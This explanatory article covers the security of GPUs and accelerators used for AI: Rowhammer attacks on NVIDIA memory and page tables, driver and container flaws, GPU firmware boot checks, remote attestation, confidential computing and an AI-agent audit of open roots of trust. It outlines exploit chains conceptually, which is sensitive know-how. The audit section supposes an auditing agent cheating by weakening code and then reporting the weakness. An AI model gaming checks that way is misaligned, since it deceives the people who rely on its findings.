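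The attack begins with Rowhammer, a physical weakness in memory chips, which store bits as electrical charges arranged in rows. If a program accesses one row very rapidly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip a bit. Researchers have known about Rowhammer in ordinary system memory for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, producing eight flips in four sections of an A6000's GDDR6 memory. Flips like these in a model's weights could reduce its accuracy by up to 80%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

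GPUBreach targets page tables instead of weights. Programs on a GPU refer to memory by virtual addresses, and page tables translate these into physical locations. The driver sets up the tables so that each program can reach only its own memory. But NVIDIA GPUs store the tables in the same memory as users' data, where Rowhammer can change them. Lin and colleagues found a way to flip a bit in one of their own program's page table entries so that the entry pointed to another page table. The program could then edit that table and give itself access to all of the GPU's memory.

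With this access, they copied the weights of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, about 16 gigabytes each, in roughly a minute and a half per model. From simple statistics on the copied numbers, they could tell which family a model came from, even after fine-tuning. They did not rebuild a working model. In another test, they watched for cryptographic keys that sat in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, and recovered the full private key in 44 of 1,000 attempts.

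They also sabotaged five image-recognition models without touching the weights, by changing a single instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix calculations. Accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the models' thousand categories. The models still produced valid answers, and their speed changed by less than 7%.

A check of the weights would not detect this attack, which is why Lin and colleagues call it stealthy, but anyone who ran even a few test images would notice the loss of accuracy. A change that caused only occasional errors would be more worrying, but they did not demonstrate one.

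The last step took the attack from the GPU to the rest of the computer. The IOMMU was on, so the GPU could reach only the parts of system memory that the kernel had assigned to it. These include buffers that the GPU and its driver use to exchange messages. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from these buffers without checking them. The driver relies on the GPU's management hardware to write correct values, but a program that controls the GPU's page tables can write there too. By supplying a false value, they made the driver write outside its buffer into other kernel memory. They then obtained a root shell, a command line with full control of the computer.

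Driver signing offers no protection here, because the attacker never loads a driver. NVIDIA's code, which the kernel has already accepted, makes the harmful write. The driver's file still matches its signature afterwards.

The demonstration assumes that an attacker can learn certain kernel addresses through some other leak. Lin and colleagues also turned off the card's error correction, which would have stopped the attack. They completed the whole attack on only one GPU model, which also concerned the conference reviewers. The driver exploit applies more widely. It worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, and on two other GPUs with simulated bit flips, including the L4, a server card.

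Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about the attack on November 11, 2025, and later informed Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. Google paid them a $600 bounty, which is small for an attack that gives full control of the host. The researchers recommend that NVIDIA check every value the driver receives from the GPU and keep page tables in a part of memory that cannot be next to users' data.

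### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in April 2026. These also corrupt GPU page tables, although at different levels of the table, and lead to control of the host. Both need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default in the firmware settings, according to Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*. Operators of AI servers may also have turned it off for speed.

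With the IOMMU off, a compromised GPU can read and write all of the host's memory, so neither attack needs a driver flaw. GPUBreach does need one, so NVIDIA could block its last step with better checks in the driver. GeForge also worked on a cheaper consumer card, the RTX 3060, where it caused 1,171 bit flips.

The next table compares the attacks on the A6000. The flip counts come from *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same university as GPUBreach. They apply when error correction is off.

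| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Defences it overcame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Lower model accuracy | None |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | None |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | IOMMU |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | None |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | IOMMU and error correction |

GDDRHammer caused far more bit flips than GPUBreach but could not get past the IOMMU. The number of flips matters much more once error correction is on.

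### Does error correction stop these attacks?

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits to correct errors. On cards such as the A6000, it can correct one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. NVIDIA recommended it against Rowhammer, and it was enough to stop the first four attacks. It takes up about 6% of the card's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. GPUBreach identifies two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on such cards.

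*GPUThor* showed that ECC is not enough to stop bit-flip attacks. Its attack causes so many flips that two or three sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. With ECC on, Lin, Qu and colleagues attacked four sections of an A6000's memory and caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, plus one three-bit error that it treated as a single-bit error and miscorrected without stopping. They used that error and the driver flaws from GPUBreach to gain root with both ECC and the IOMMU on. Some of the detected errors were also useful because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects one, which was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off. The preparation took about four days.

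An attacker who only wants to disrupt service has an easier task. On the A6000, each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, and the attack caused about one such error an hour. If recovery takes 18 minutes, the server is unavailable more than a fifth of the time.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* overstated these results by reporting that the attack gave root on four workstation cards with ECC enabled. Lin, Qu and colleagues found bit flips on four cards, but they tested the attack with ECC enabled on only one, the A6000. They rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn ECC on.

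Large AI servers mostly use a different kind of memory. The GPUs in a DGX B300, for example, have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of chips stacked beside the processor. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30 with HBM2. *GPUThor* also found none on several newer cards with GDDR6, including the L4 and L40 server cards.

These results do not prove that such GPUs are immune. Memory chips contain their own defences against Rowhammer, and defeating each design may require a different pattern of memory accesses. NVIDIA's notice lists GPUs from Ampere through Blackwell, the B300's generation, as possibly affected. HBM3 can correct errors inside the memory chips, but researchers have already defeated similar protection in DDR5 system memory. Newer server GPUs can also confine a detected error to the program that caused it, which reduces disruption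 but does not help against undetected errors.

Nobody has publicly shown that these attacks work on the GPUs that hold the largest models, but companies that rent out A6000s or similar cards face a demonstrated risk. For everyone else, the driver flaws matter more because they do not depend on the type of memory. An attacker who gained control of a GPU in some other way might also be able to use them.

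### Flaws in the driver and the Container Toolkit

Attackers may not need a technique as elaborate as Rowhammer, because NVIDIA regularly fixes driver flaws that ordinary programs could exploit. Its May 2026 update fixed 14, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The worst, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It is a use-after-free flaw, meaning the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker could exploit it to run code, gain privileges or steal data.

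The next large set was much bigger, with 98 flaws in NVIDIA's GPU driver disclosed on September 30, 2026, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). NVIDIA rated 63 of them high and 35 medium. They affect firmware and the kernel-level parts of the Windows and Linux drivers, and some let an attacker read or write outside the proper area of memory. NVIDIA also disclosed a critical flaw in its vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The increase does not necessarily mean the driver got worse, since more people or better tools may have been looking for flaws.

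The NVIDIA Container Toolkit is another weak point. A container packages a program with the files it needs, and cloud companies use containers to run many customers' jobs on one server. Unlike virtual machines, containers share the host's kernel. The toolkit gives a container access to the GPU and the driver's files, and it runs as root on the host while it prepares a container that a customer may have written.

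In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container reach the host's files and take over the server. The fix was incomplete, so NVIDIA released another in February 2025. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a different flaw, CVE-2025-23266, with a similar result. Both flaws scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. The kernel's signature checks could not have stopped either attack, because the toolkit is an ordinary program outside the kernel.

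On a server with a single customer, these flaws mostly expose that customer's own data, but on a shared server, one customer could use them to read another's prompts or model weights. A company that serves models through containers may also run code from its users or from AI agents, and a flaw in the toolkit or driver could let that code escape its container.

### Reducing the risk

Operators can fix known flaws by updating quickly, but to update a GPU driver, an administrator has to stop every job that uses the GPU, and a training run may occupy thousands of GPUs for weeks. Companies that serve models can more easily update a few servers at a time while the others take over their traffic. NVIDIA published driver bulletins in October 2025 and January 2026 before the one in May, according to GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026). An operator who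 updates only once a year would miss several sets of fixes.

An update does not fix Rowhammer, because the flaw is in the hardware. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, summarized NVIDIA's August 2026 advice on GPUThor. NVIDIA recommends turning on both ECC and the IOMMU, using data-centre GPUs where security matters most, reviewing how customers share GPUs, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A sudden rise in corrected errors may reveal an attack, although the GPUThor team found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. GPUThor has no CVE number, the standard label for a known flaw, so tools that search for these numbers may not warn operators about it.

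Operators can also allow only specific versions of the driver, for example by keeping a list of hashes for the current driver and one tested replacement and refusing everything else. On Linux, a simpler step is to load the necessary modules during start-up and then prevent the kernel from loading more until the next restart. This stops an intruder from adding an old driver later, unless they can also change the start-up files. It does not protect against flaws in the current driver.

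The most reliable protection against other customers is to give each one a whole machine. A customer who breaks out of a container or takes over the kernel then finds nobody else's data in memory. This costs more, because a customer who needs one GPU may have to pay for eight. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU is a cheaper alternative that divides one GPU into partitions, but GPUBreach lists its resistance to the paper's attack as unknown.

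Renting each customer a whole machine does not protect them if the previous customer changed the server's firmware, so the provider needs to check or restore the firmware between rentals.

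## How does a GPU check its own firmware?

The signature on a GPU driver covers code that runs on the server's main processor. But besides the thousands of units that do AI calculations, a modern GPU contains several small processors that start the GPU, manage its memory and handle its encryption keys. These processors run their own firmware, which neither UEFI Secure Boot nor the kernel's driver checks cover, so NVIDIA's GPUs have a separate verified boot sequence.

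An attacker who got past the firmware check would gain a lot, because the GPU's most privileged firmware can access almost everything on the chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*. On a server that runs models, that presumably includes the weights in the GPU's memory.

### From power-on to the main firmware

In NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include the H100 and the B300, the root of trust is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP). This small processor inside the GPU starts as soon as the power comes on, without waiting for the main processor. Its first code sits in read-only memory (ROM), which the factory builds into the chip. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence:

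1. The FSP completes its own secure boot while the driver waits.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the memory address of the next firmware stage, called the FMC. The message also contains a SHA-384 hash (a longer relative of SHA-256), an RSA-3K public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks and starts GSP-RM, the GPU's main firmware, which manages the GPU's resources.
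5. The FSP tells the driver whether the start-up succeeded.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced this process on an H100 by intercepting the driver's communication with the GPU. The FMC and GSP-RM usually come with the driver, which first places them in ordinary system memory. The FSP copies the FMC from there before checking its signature, and the FMC does the same with GSP-RM.

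The order matters because an attacker who controls the kernel can change system memory at any time. If the FSP checked the file before copying it, the attacker could swap the file between the two steps. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and Caliptra, an open design described below, had one.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that once the firmware is running, hardware prevents anyone from modifying it until the next reset. This protection is stronger than UEFI Secure Boot, which does not stop an attacker from changing the kernel in memory after start-up. However, the GPU's protection covers only firmware. The GPUBreach attack changed page tables and a calculation library in the GPU's memory, so a firmware check would not have detected it.

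### Whose key does the GPU accept?

The driver sends the public key in the same message as the signature. If the FSP accepted any key, an attacker could sign malicious firmware with their own private key and send the matching public key. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA. It must therefore have some way to verify that the key belongs to NVIDIA, but the kernel documentation does not describe it.

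Chip makers usually burn a hash of the accepted public key into the hardware, as Intel does with Boot Guard. The hash is stored in fuses, tiny links in the chip that cannot be restored once burned. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes this method for Jetson, its line of chips for robots and other devices. Jetson Thor accepts 16 keys, and its fuses hold a single hash that covers all of them. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs may use a similar method.

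The kernel documentation's mention of RSA-3K also seems to be out of date for some chips. An RSA-3K signature is 384 bytes long. In a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, Tabi (2026) gave that length for a Hopper chip but 96 bytes for two Blackwell chips, GB100 and GB202. NVIDIA has probably switched these two chips to signatures made with the elliptic curve P-384, which are 96 bytes long according to CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra documentation.

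### The longer Ampere chain

NVIDIA's earlier Ampere generation includes the A100 and the A6000. On these GPUs, the driver has to coordinate several processors and pieces of firmware.

The driver first takes a program called FWSEC from the card's ROM and runs it on the GPU System Processor (GSP), where it sets up a write-protected area of memory. The driver then loads a program called Booter onto SEC2, the GPU's security processor. SEC2's boot ROM checks Booter, and Booter checks and starts GSP-RM.

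SEC2 then needs new firmware for normal operation, but only a program with the highest privilege level can load it, and GSP-RM runs at a lower level. The GPU System Processor therefore has to pause GSP-RM, run a more privileged program that loads SEC2's firmware, and resume GSP-RM.

Developers can make a mistake at every handover, so Hopper's single message to the FSP is an improvement. However, some of the complexity may only have moved inside the GPU. Gu and colleagues could not see how the GPU System Processor starts SEC2 on Hopper, because that handover happens inside the chip.

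### The separate chip on the board

Some GPU boards also have an external root of trust, a separate security chip that starts before the FSP. Gu and colleagues identify it as Microchip's CEC1736. An NVIDIA engineer explains in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* that this chip controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware. It authorizes updates to that memory and checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's boot ROM checks it again.

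Because two chips check the firmware, an attacker who finds a flaw in one chip's checking code still has to get past the other. This second check probably does not help against a stolen NVIDIA signing key, since both chips presumably accept NVIDIA's signature. The external chip can also give the management controller a signed report on itself and on the flash memory. Its certificates lead back to NVIDIA, which does not support alternatives (NVIDIA, 2025), so an operator cannot replace NVIDIA as the authority behind these reports.

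Servers use such chips for more than GPUs. NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* lists one for the management controller of the DGX H100 and H200 and another for the main processor's UEFI firmware. Both chips run firmware that can contain flaws, so operators have to install NVIDIA's updates for them too.

### Rollback protection

A GPU that accepts every firmware version NVIDIA has signed is open to rollback, in which an attacker replaces the current firmware with an older version that has known flaws. The driver supplies the FMC and GSP-RM each time it starts the GPU, so an intruder who controls the kernel could supply older signed versions without rewriting a memory chip.

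To prevent this, a manufacturer can set a minimum version number, as SBAT does for Linux bootloaders. If the manufacturer burns that number into the chip's fuses, an attacker cannot lower it.

NVIDIA introduced firmware revocation with its Turing and Ampere generations. On Ampere GPUs, the Linux driver reads a version number from the fuses to choose the right signature for the most privileged firmware. This suggests that NVIDIA can retire old versions by burning more fuses.

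NVIDIA does not support downgrading Hopper boards used for confidential computing from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, according to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* set a similar limit for a network card, at version 40.45.1020. "Not supported" may mean that the hardware rejects the older version, or only that NVIDIA does not promise it will work. An operator who relies on this limit as a defence should test whether the device rejects the old firmware.

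Rollback protection also makes a bad update harder to undo. Hopper firmware 1.6.0, for example, could make a GPU disappear from the server during start-up in one confidential computing mode, a problem that version 1.7.0 avoids. If a future release has a similar fault and the hardware blocks older versions, operators will have to wait for NVIDIA to fix it. They can limit the damage by trying each release on a few servers first.

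### AMD and Google

AMD's GPUs work similarly to NVIDIA's. AMD's open-source Linux driver passes firmware to the Platform Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU, which validates the firmware and loads it onto the GPU's other processors.

Google designed its own security chip, Titan, to check its servers' firmware when the servers start. Customers who rent Google's TPU accelerators through its cloud have to rely on Google for these checks because Google controls the machines.

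AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA also worked together to start Caliptra, a root of trust whose design anyone can inspect.

### Open roots of trust

Caliptra is a security block that chip makers can build into data-centre chips, and its job is similar to the FSP's. Its ROM checks two firmware stages and starts the first, which then starts the second. The second stage offers more than 100 commands to the rest of the chip and must control which callers can use each one.

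OpenTitan's first design, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip. Google's Chromebook laptops and other products use OpenTitan. Earl Grey's ROM checks a stage called ROM_EXT, which checks the owner's firmware and limits what that firmware can do. OpenPRoT is firmware for separate chips that check a server's other components before letting them start, much like the external root of trust on NVIDIA's boards.

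Supporters of open designs argue that outsiders should be able to test the root of trust, because everyone has to assume it behaves correctly. NVIDIA's design is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not determine which component sets up confidential computing on the GPU. It is the FSP according to an NVIDIA talk, but SEC2 according to NVIDIA's patents. They also read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100 in confidential mode. NVIDIA hides almost all of these registers from the host in that mode, but 1,042 still returned non-zero values. Without public documentation, the researchers could not tell whether this exposure was a risk.

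They could have looked up the answer if the design had been open. But publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone reviews it carefully, and attackers can read it too.

### Mjolnir: AI agents audit the open designs

*MJOLNIR* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., November 2026) reports the results of a review of all three projects by AI agents. Most of the team did the work while at Google, and Lundin works on Caliptra. Their system, Mjolnir, looks for flaws in firmware and in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which engineers turn into a chip's circuits.

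Many automated tools find bugs by making a program crash, but a flaw in a root of trust may not cause a crash. Caliptra, for instance, accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller had permission to give them. This could let the caller read or write arbitrary memory while the code ran normally.

Deliberate protections can also look like mistakes. OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These values differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips one bit with a voltage glitch cannot turn "false" into "true". An agent that doesn't know this may report the unusual values as an error, or miss places where a developer forgot to use them.

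Mjolnir gives its agents a description, at most 90 lines long, of the threats to each project. One agent studies the project, writes a summary and answers the other agents' questions. Auditor agents then examine the source files in parallel, one file each, and another agent merges duplicate reports. A skeptical reviewer rejects any report that the code does not support.

For each remaining report, another agent tries to write a test that triggers the flaw, using the project's own test tools. An agent could cheat by weakening the code and then reporting the weakness. To prevent this, an automatic check accepts only changes to test files, and the reviewer examines the test and its output. The automatic check can still miss a change to non-test code in the same file as a test. If the test doesn't trigger the flaw, Mjolnir keeps the report open as unverified unless the attempt shows that the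 flaw is not exploitable.

Three Caliptra maintainers judged reports on the project's runtime firmware without knowing which system had produced them. The maintainers judged all 24 reports from three runs of Mjolnir with Gemini 3.8 Flash to be real security bugs. For single agents using the same model without Mjolnir's other stages, precision, the share of reports that were real bugs, was between 67% and 79%. Mjolnir's precision fell to 76% without the threat description and to 80% without the agent that studies the project. With Gemini 4 Argon, 10 of 12 sampled reports were real, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5, all three were.

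The perfect score is less certain than it looks because maintainers who judged the same report agreed only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance after a standard statistical correction. One maintainer often rejected reports of missing protections if an attacker could not exploit the gap by itself. The research team settled the disputes by checking the code, and 6 of the 24 confirmed reports depended on those decisions. Without the disputed reports, Mjolnir still scored 18 out of 18.

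High precision can also obscure how little a model finds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made no confirmed mistakes, but it rejected 97% of the candidates that reached its first review and left an average of one report per run, compared with about 23 for Argon.

To measure what Mjolnir misses, MacDonald and colleagues took Caliptra's core firmware from March 2026 and listed 34 security bugs that developers fixed between April and October. Both Gemini models' training data ended in March, so it should not include the fixes. The table compares Mjolnir with the best single agent using the same model.

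| Type of bug | Total | Mjolnir with Flash | Single agent with Flash | Mjolnir with Argon | Single agent with Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a CVE number | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed without a CVE number | 22 | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Missing extra protections | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 7 | 17 | 12 |

Each system ran only once per model, so small differences may be due to luck. But even the best result covers only half of the bugs. Some of the bugs undermined the checks a root of trust exists to perform. One let an attacker bypass authentication of a firmware update. Another, the time-of-check flaw mentioned earlier, let an attacker bypass secure boot by changing firmware in external memory after Caliptra had checked it.

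With Flash, the auditors found 18 of the known bugs, but the reviewers wrongly discarded eight of them, including the time-of-check flaw. With Argon, the auditors found 19 and the reviewers wrongly discarded two. A stronger model may therefore help more with judging reports than with finding bugs. Mjolnir missed ten of the ordinary bugs with both models. Finding most of these required knowledge of an outside standard or of how the hardware behaves across resets.

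**New bugs.** Maintainers confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as previously unknown security bugs:

- 37 in Caliptra's runtime firmware
- 9 in the firmware for Caliptra's companion control unit
- 3 in OpenTitan's ROM_EXT
- 5 in the RTL code of OpenTitan's Earl Grey
- 10 in OpenPRoT

There are probably fewer than 37 distinct bugs, because the total comes from nine runs and MacDonald and colleagues did not remove repeats between runs. The total also includes missing protections that matter only if an attacker has some other ability, such as physical access. The team tested on simulated hardware. It is withholding the details while developers prepare fixes.

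A single scan is not enough. In five runs with Flash on the same firmware, Mjolnir reported about 25 different issues, and 16 of them appeared in only one run. Repeated scans are affordable, though. A run on Caliptra's runtime firmware cost about $180 with Flash and $31 with Argon, which has a higher price per word but read much less text. Three projects now use Mjolnir to check proposed changes, and it scanned more than 800 of them in four months.

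### Flaws that nobody can patch

Developers can fix most firmware by releasing a new version, but they cannot change a boot ROM or a circuit after the chip is manufactured. The ROM's contents are part of the chip's physical structure, so an attacker cannot rewrite them either. This makes the ROM a good root of trust, but it also means that any mistake in it is permanent.

In 2018, hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip that let owners of the Nintendo Switch game console run their own software on it. Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the ones it had already sold. The attack required physical access, so a similar flaw in an AI accelerator would be most useful to someone in the supply chain or the data centre.

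Later firmware can sometimes avoid using a faulty circuit, but it cannot help if the flaw lets an attacker take control before that firmware runs. The operator then has to replace the chip or restrict access to it. The manufacturer would first have to produce a corrected version, and replacing tens of thousands of accelerators could take months.

The best time to find such flaws is therefore before the factory makes the chip. An open project can invite anyone to review the design during that period, and Mjolnir shows that even a cheap automated review finds flaws that human developers missed. After production, openness also helps attackers. They can use Mjolnir's public code to scan the ROM and circuit designs of chips already in use, and the developers cannot repair the flaws they find. If many companies build the same design into their chips, one permanent flaw could affect all of them.

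On balance, the 64 findings support open designs more than they count against them. Nobody has published a comparable audit of NVIDIA's FSP, so the findings can't show that open roots of trust have more flaws than closed ones. The Tegra flaw shows that a closed boot ROM can also have serious flaws, and that outsiders can find them. Secrecy may make flaws harder to find, but it also excludes most of the people who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

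Buyers must still trust the manufacturer even when a design is open. They can read Caliptra's published code but cannot easily confirm that the factory built the same circuits into the chip. The chip maker also decides which firmware to sign.

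## How can someone elsewhere check what a machine has started?

The checks described so far all take place inside the server, and a compromised server can give a false report of what it is running. Remote attestation instead uses a report that the hardware signs with a key that ordinary software on the server cannot read. An AI company can use this report to decide whether to send its model weights to a rented machine, and users can use it to decide whether to send their data there.

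### How the exchange works

The person or program that wants to check the machine is the verifier. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The device signs the nonce together with its measurements, the hashes it recorded during start-up.
3. The verifier checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the manufacturer's root certificate.
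4. It asks the manufacturer whether any of those certificates have been revoked.
5. It compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of known, approved versions.

For the main processor, the signed report often comes from the TPM and is called a quote. It covers the nonce and the register values the verifier asked for. The server also sends its log of individual hashes, which the verifier checks against the register values.

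GPUs and network cards generally use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages for requesting a device's certificates and signed measurements. The device and the requester can also use SPDM to agree on keys for encrypting later messages.

An H100's report contains 64 measurement records, and five certificates connect it to NVIDIA, according to Gu and colleagues. The GPU supplies two and the driver supplies the other three, including the root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the supplied root with its own copy. The verifier then downloads from NVIDIA signed reference values for the driver and the firmware stored on the card.

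### Why changed firmware gets a different key

If firmware could read a permanent signing key, a single flawed version would let an attacker copy the key and sign false reports from then on. AMD's first two generations of encrypted virtual machines had this weakness. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that an attacker could install old firmware, extract the key and forge a report for any version.

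The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), an industry standard, avoids this by calculating a new secret from the firmware itself:

firmware secret = HMAC(device secret, H(firmware))

HMAC is a hash calculation that also takes a secret key as input. The device secret is unique to each chip, and only the first code the chip runs, which cannot be changed, can read it. That code calculates the firmware secret, blocks access to the device secret until the next reset, and then starts the firmware. The device generates its signing keys from the firmware secret.

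If an attacker changes the firmware, its hash changes, and so do the secret and keys derived from it. The altered firmware can't calculate the original keys because it can't read the device secret. Each signing key's certificate also lists the hash of the corresponding firmware, so the verifier can see which firmware signed the report. NVIDIA's GPUs similarly combine a secret from the chip's fuses with firmware measurements to produce the key that signs reports.

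AMD's newer processors use the firmware's version number instead of its hash. In simplified form:

seed for version v = root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The chip gives version 10 a seed hashed 245 times and version 11 the same seed hashed 244 times. Anyone with version 11's seed can hash it once more to get version 10's, but nobody can feasibly reverse the hash. An attacker who breaks version 10 therefore can't sign as version 11. Shen and Qin point out that switching to DICE would have drawbacks for AMD: newer firmware could no longer produce an older version's keys, something AMD deliberately supports, and two releases could not share a version number.

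### Releasing the key to model weights

Suppose an AI company rents a server from a cloud provider that it does not fully trust. It uploads its model weights in encrypted form and keeps the decryption key in a key service on its own premises. On the rented server, it runs a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the provider cannot read it. The key service releases the key as follows:

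1. The VM generates a new key pair and asks for the weights key.
2. The key service replies with a nonce.
3. The main processor signs a report with the hash of the VM's initial software and the processor's firmware version. The report has a small field that the VM can fill in, where it puts a hash of the nonce and its new public key.
4. The GPU signs a report with the same nonce and its own measurements.
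5. The key service checks both reports. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights key with the VM's public key and sends it.

The public key in step 3 matters because the provider carries all of this traffic. Without that key, the provider could forward a genuine report, substitute its own public key, and receive the weights key.

NVIDIA's signature check should stop altered GPU firmware from starting, so the GPU would produce no report. If an attacker gets past that check but the GPU still measures the firmware correctly, the hash will not match any reference value. The attacker could send the original firmware's certificate instead, but could not produce a matching signature. In either case, the key service refuses to release the key. It also refuses if someone has changed the VM's software, for example to copy the decrypted weights elsewhere, because the hash in the processor's report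 will be wrong.

**An outdated version** is harder to catch because its signature is genuine. NVIDIA's verifier reads the version numbers in the report and downloads the reference values for those versions, so an old release could still match unless NVIDIA has withdrawn it. The key service therefore needs its own rule, such as a minimum version, and someone has to raise that minimum after every important fix. For example, after Google's researchers found a flaw that could let attackers load malicious microcode into AMD processors, AMD released an update that a confidential VM can check for through attestation, but this helps a key service only if it checks for the update.

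**A replayed report** fails because it contains an old nonce. An attacker may have recorded a valid report before compromising the server, but changing its nonce would invalidate the signature.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the H100. The feature works only with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor, because data passes through that processor's memory on its way to the GPU.

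The provider switches the mode on and resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then wipes its memory and sets up a hardware firewall that blocks the host from most of that memory. The VM checks the GPU's attestation report before allowing programs to use it. When the customer leaves, the GPU resets and wipes its memory again. The GPU also has a developer mode, which NVIDIA says follows the same workflow with the security protections disabled, so a verifier has to check which mode the GPU is in.

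The CPU blocks the GPU from reading the confidential VM's memory directly, so the driver inside the VM encrypts data and puts it in a shared buffer. The GPU copies the data from there, decrypts it and holds it unencrypted. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that the design relies on the firewall because the GPU's memory sits in the same package as its processor. Reading that memory directly would mean opening the package and probing the connections inside, which they consider highly impractical.

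Large models need several GPUs. On Hopper, NVIDIA supports this by giving one customer a whole group, but the data the GPUs exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, is not encrypted. Blackwell encrypts it, and a provider can divide an eight-GPU server between customers. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran confidential workloads for two customers side by side on a B300 server, with two GPUs each. They also found that customers cannot attest the provider-run software that programs the NVLink switches, or the routes it sets up.

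The most detailed independent study of the system is by Gu and colleagues, who published a revised version at the MLSys conference in 2026. They traced how the GPU starts and recorded the traffic between an H100 and a confidential VM. The contents of commands were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not. Someone who controls the host could see when the driver calls the GPU's firmware and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of the calls. The duration of a transfer also revealed something about its size. The signals reporting that the GPU has finished wiping memory were unprotected, so an attacker could tamper with them.

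These leaks are peripheral, and the study did not show anyone reading weights or prompts. But it could not examine the most important path, which carries the weights and prompts through NVIDIA's CUDA software. That software is closed, so the researchers could only say how it should protect them. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

### The cost in speed

The GPU itself runs about as fast in confidential mode as outside it. Yin and Wang measured large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. Moving data is what slows down. Copying from main memory to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second for a single program, and every small copy has a fixed cost as well. The effect on a real model therefore depends on how often the software moves data, and published figures vary widely:

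- NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance. In its 14 tests of a large Qwen model on B300s, the loss ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged just under 4%.
- Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a loss of 1% to 3% on B200s with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard configurations. Training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower.
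- Yin and Wang measured losses of 13% to 27% when serving models at full load on B300s. At a lower, fixed rate of requests, the loss was only about 1%.

These authors all work for companies that sell confidential computing, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, they agree that much of the lost speed is due to software written for ordinary GPUs. The serving program vLLM, for example, normally saves time by copying one result while it prepares the next. In confidential mode the copies have to wait for each other, and trying to overlap them slows the program further. Turning this feature off recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one designed for confidential mode.

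Using more than one server is a bigger problem. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so data for another server has to go through the main processor. They did not measure how much this slows training, and their training result covers only one server. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs across many servers, so they could lose more than the 10% to 13% measured on one.

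### Services that publish the software they attest to

A company can use attestation to check its own software on someone else's server because it knows what the hashes should be. Ordinary chatbot users don't know this, so a hash means little to them unless they, or someone they trust, can inspect the software it was computed from.

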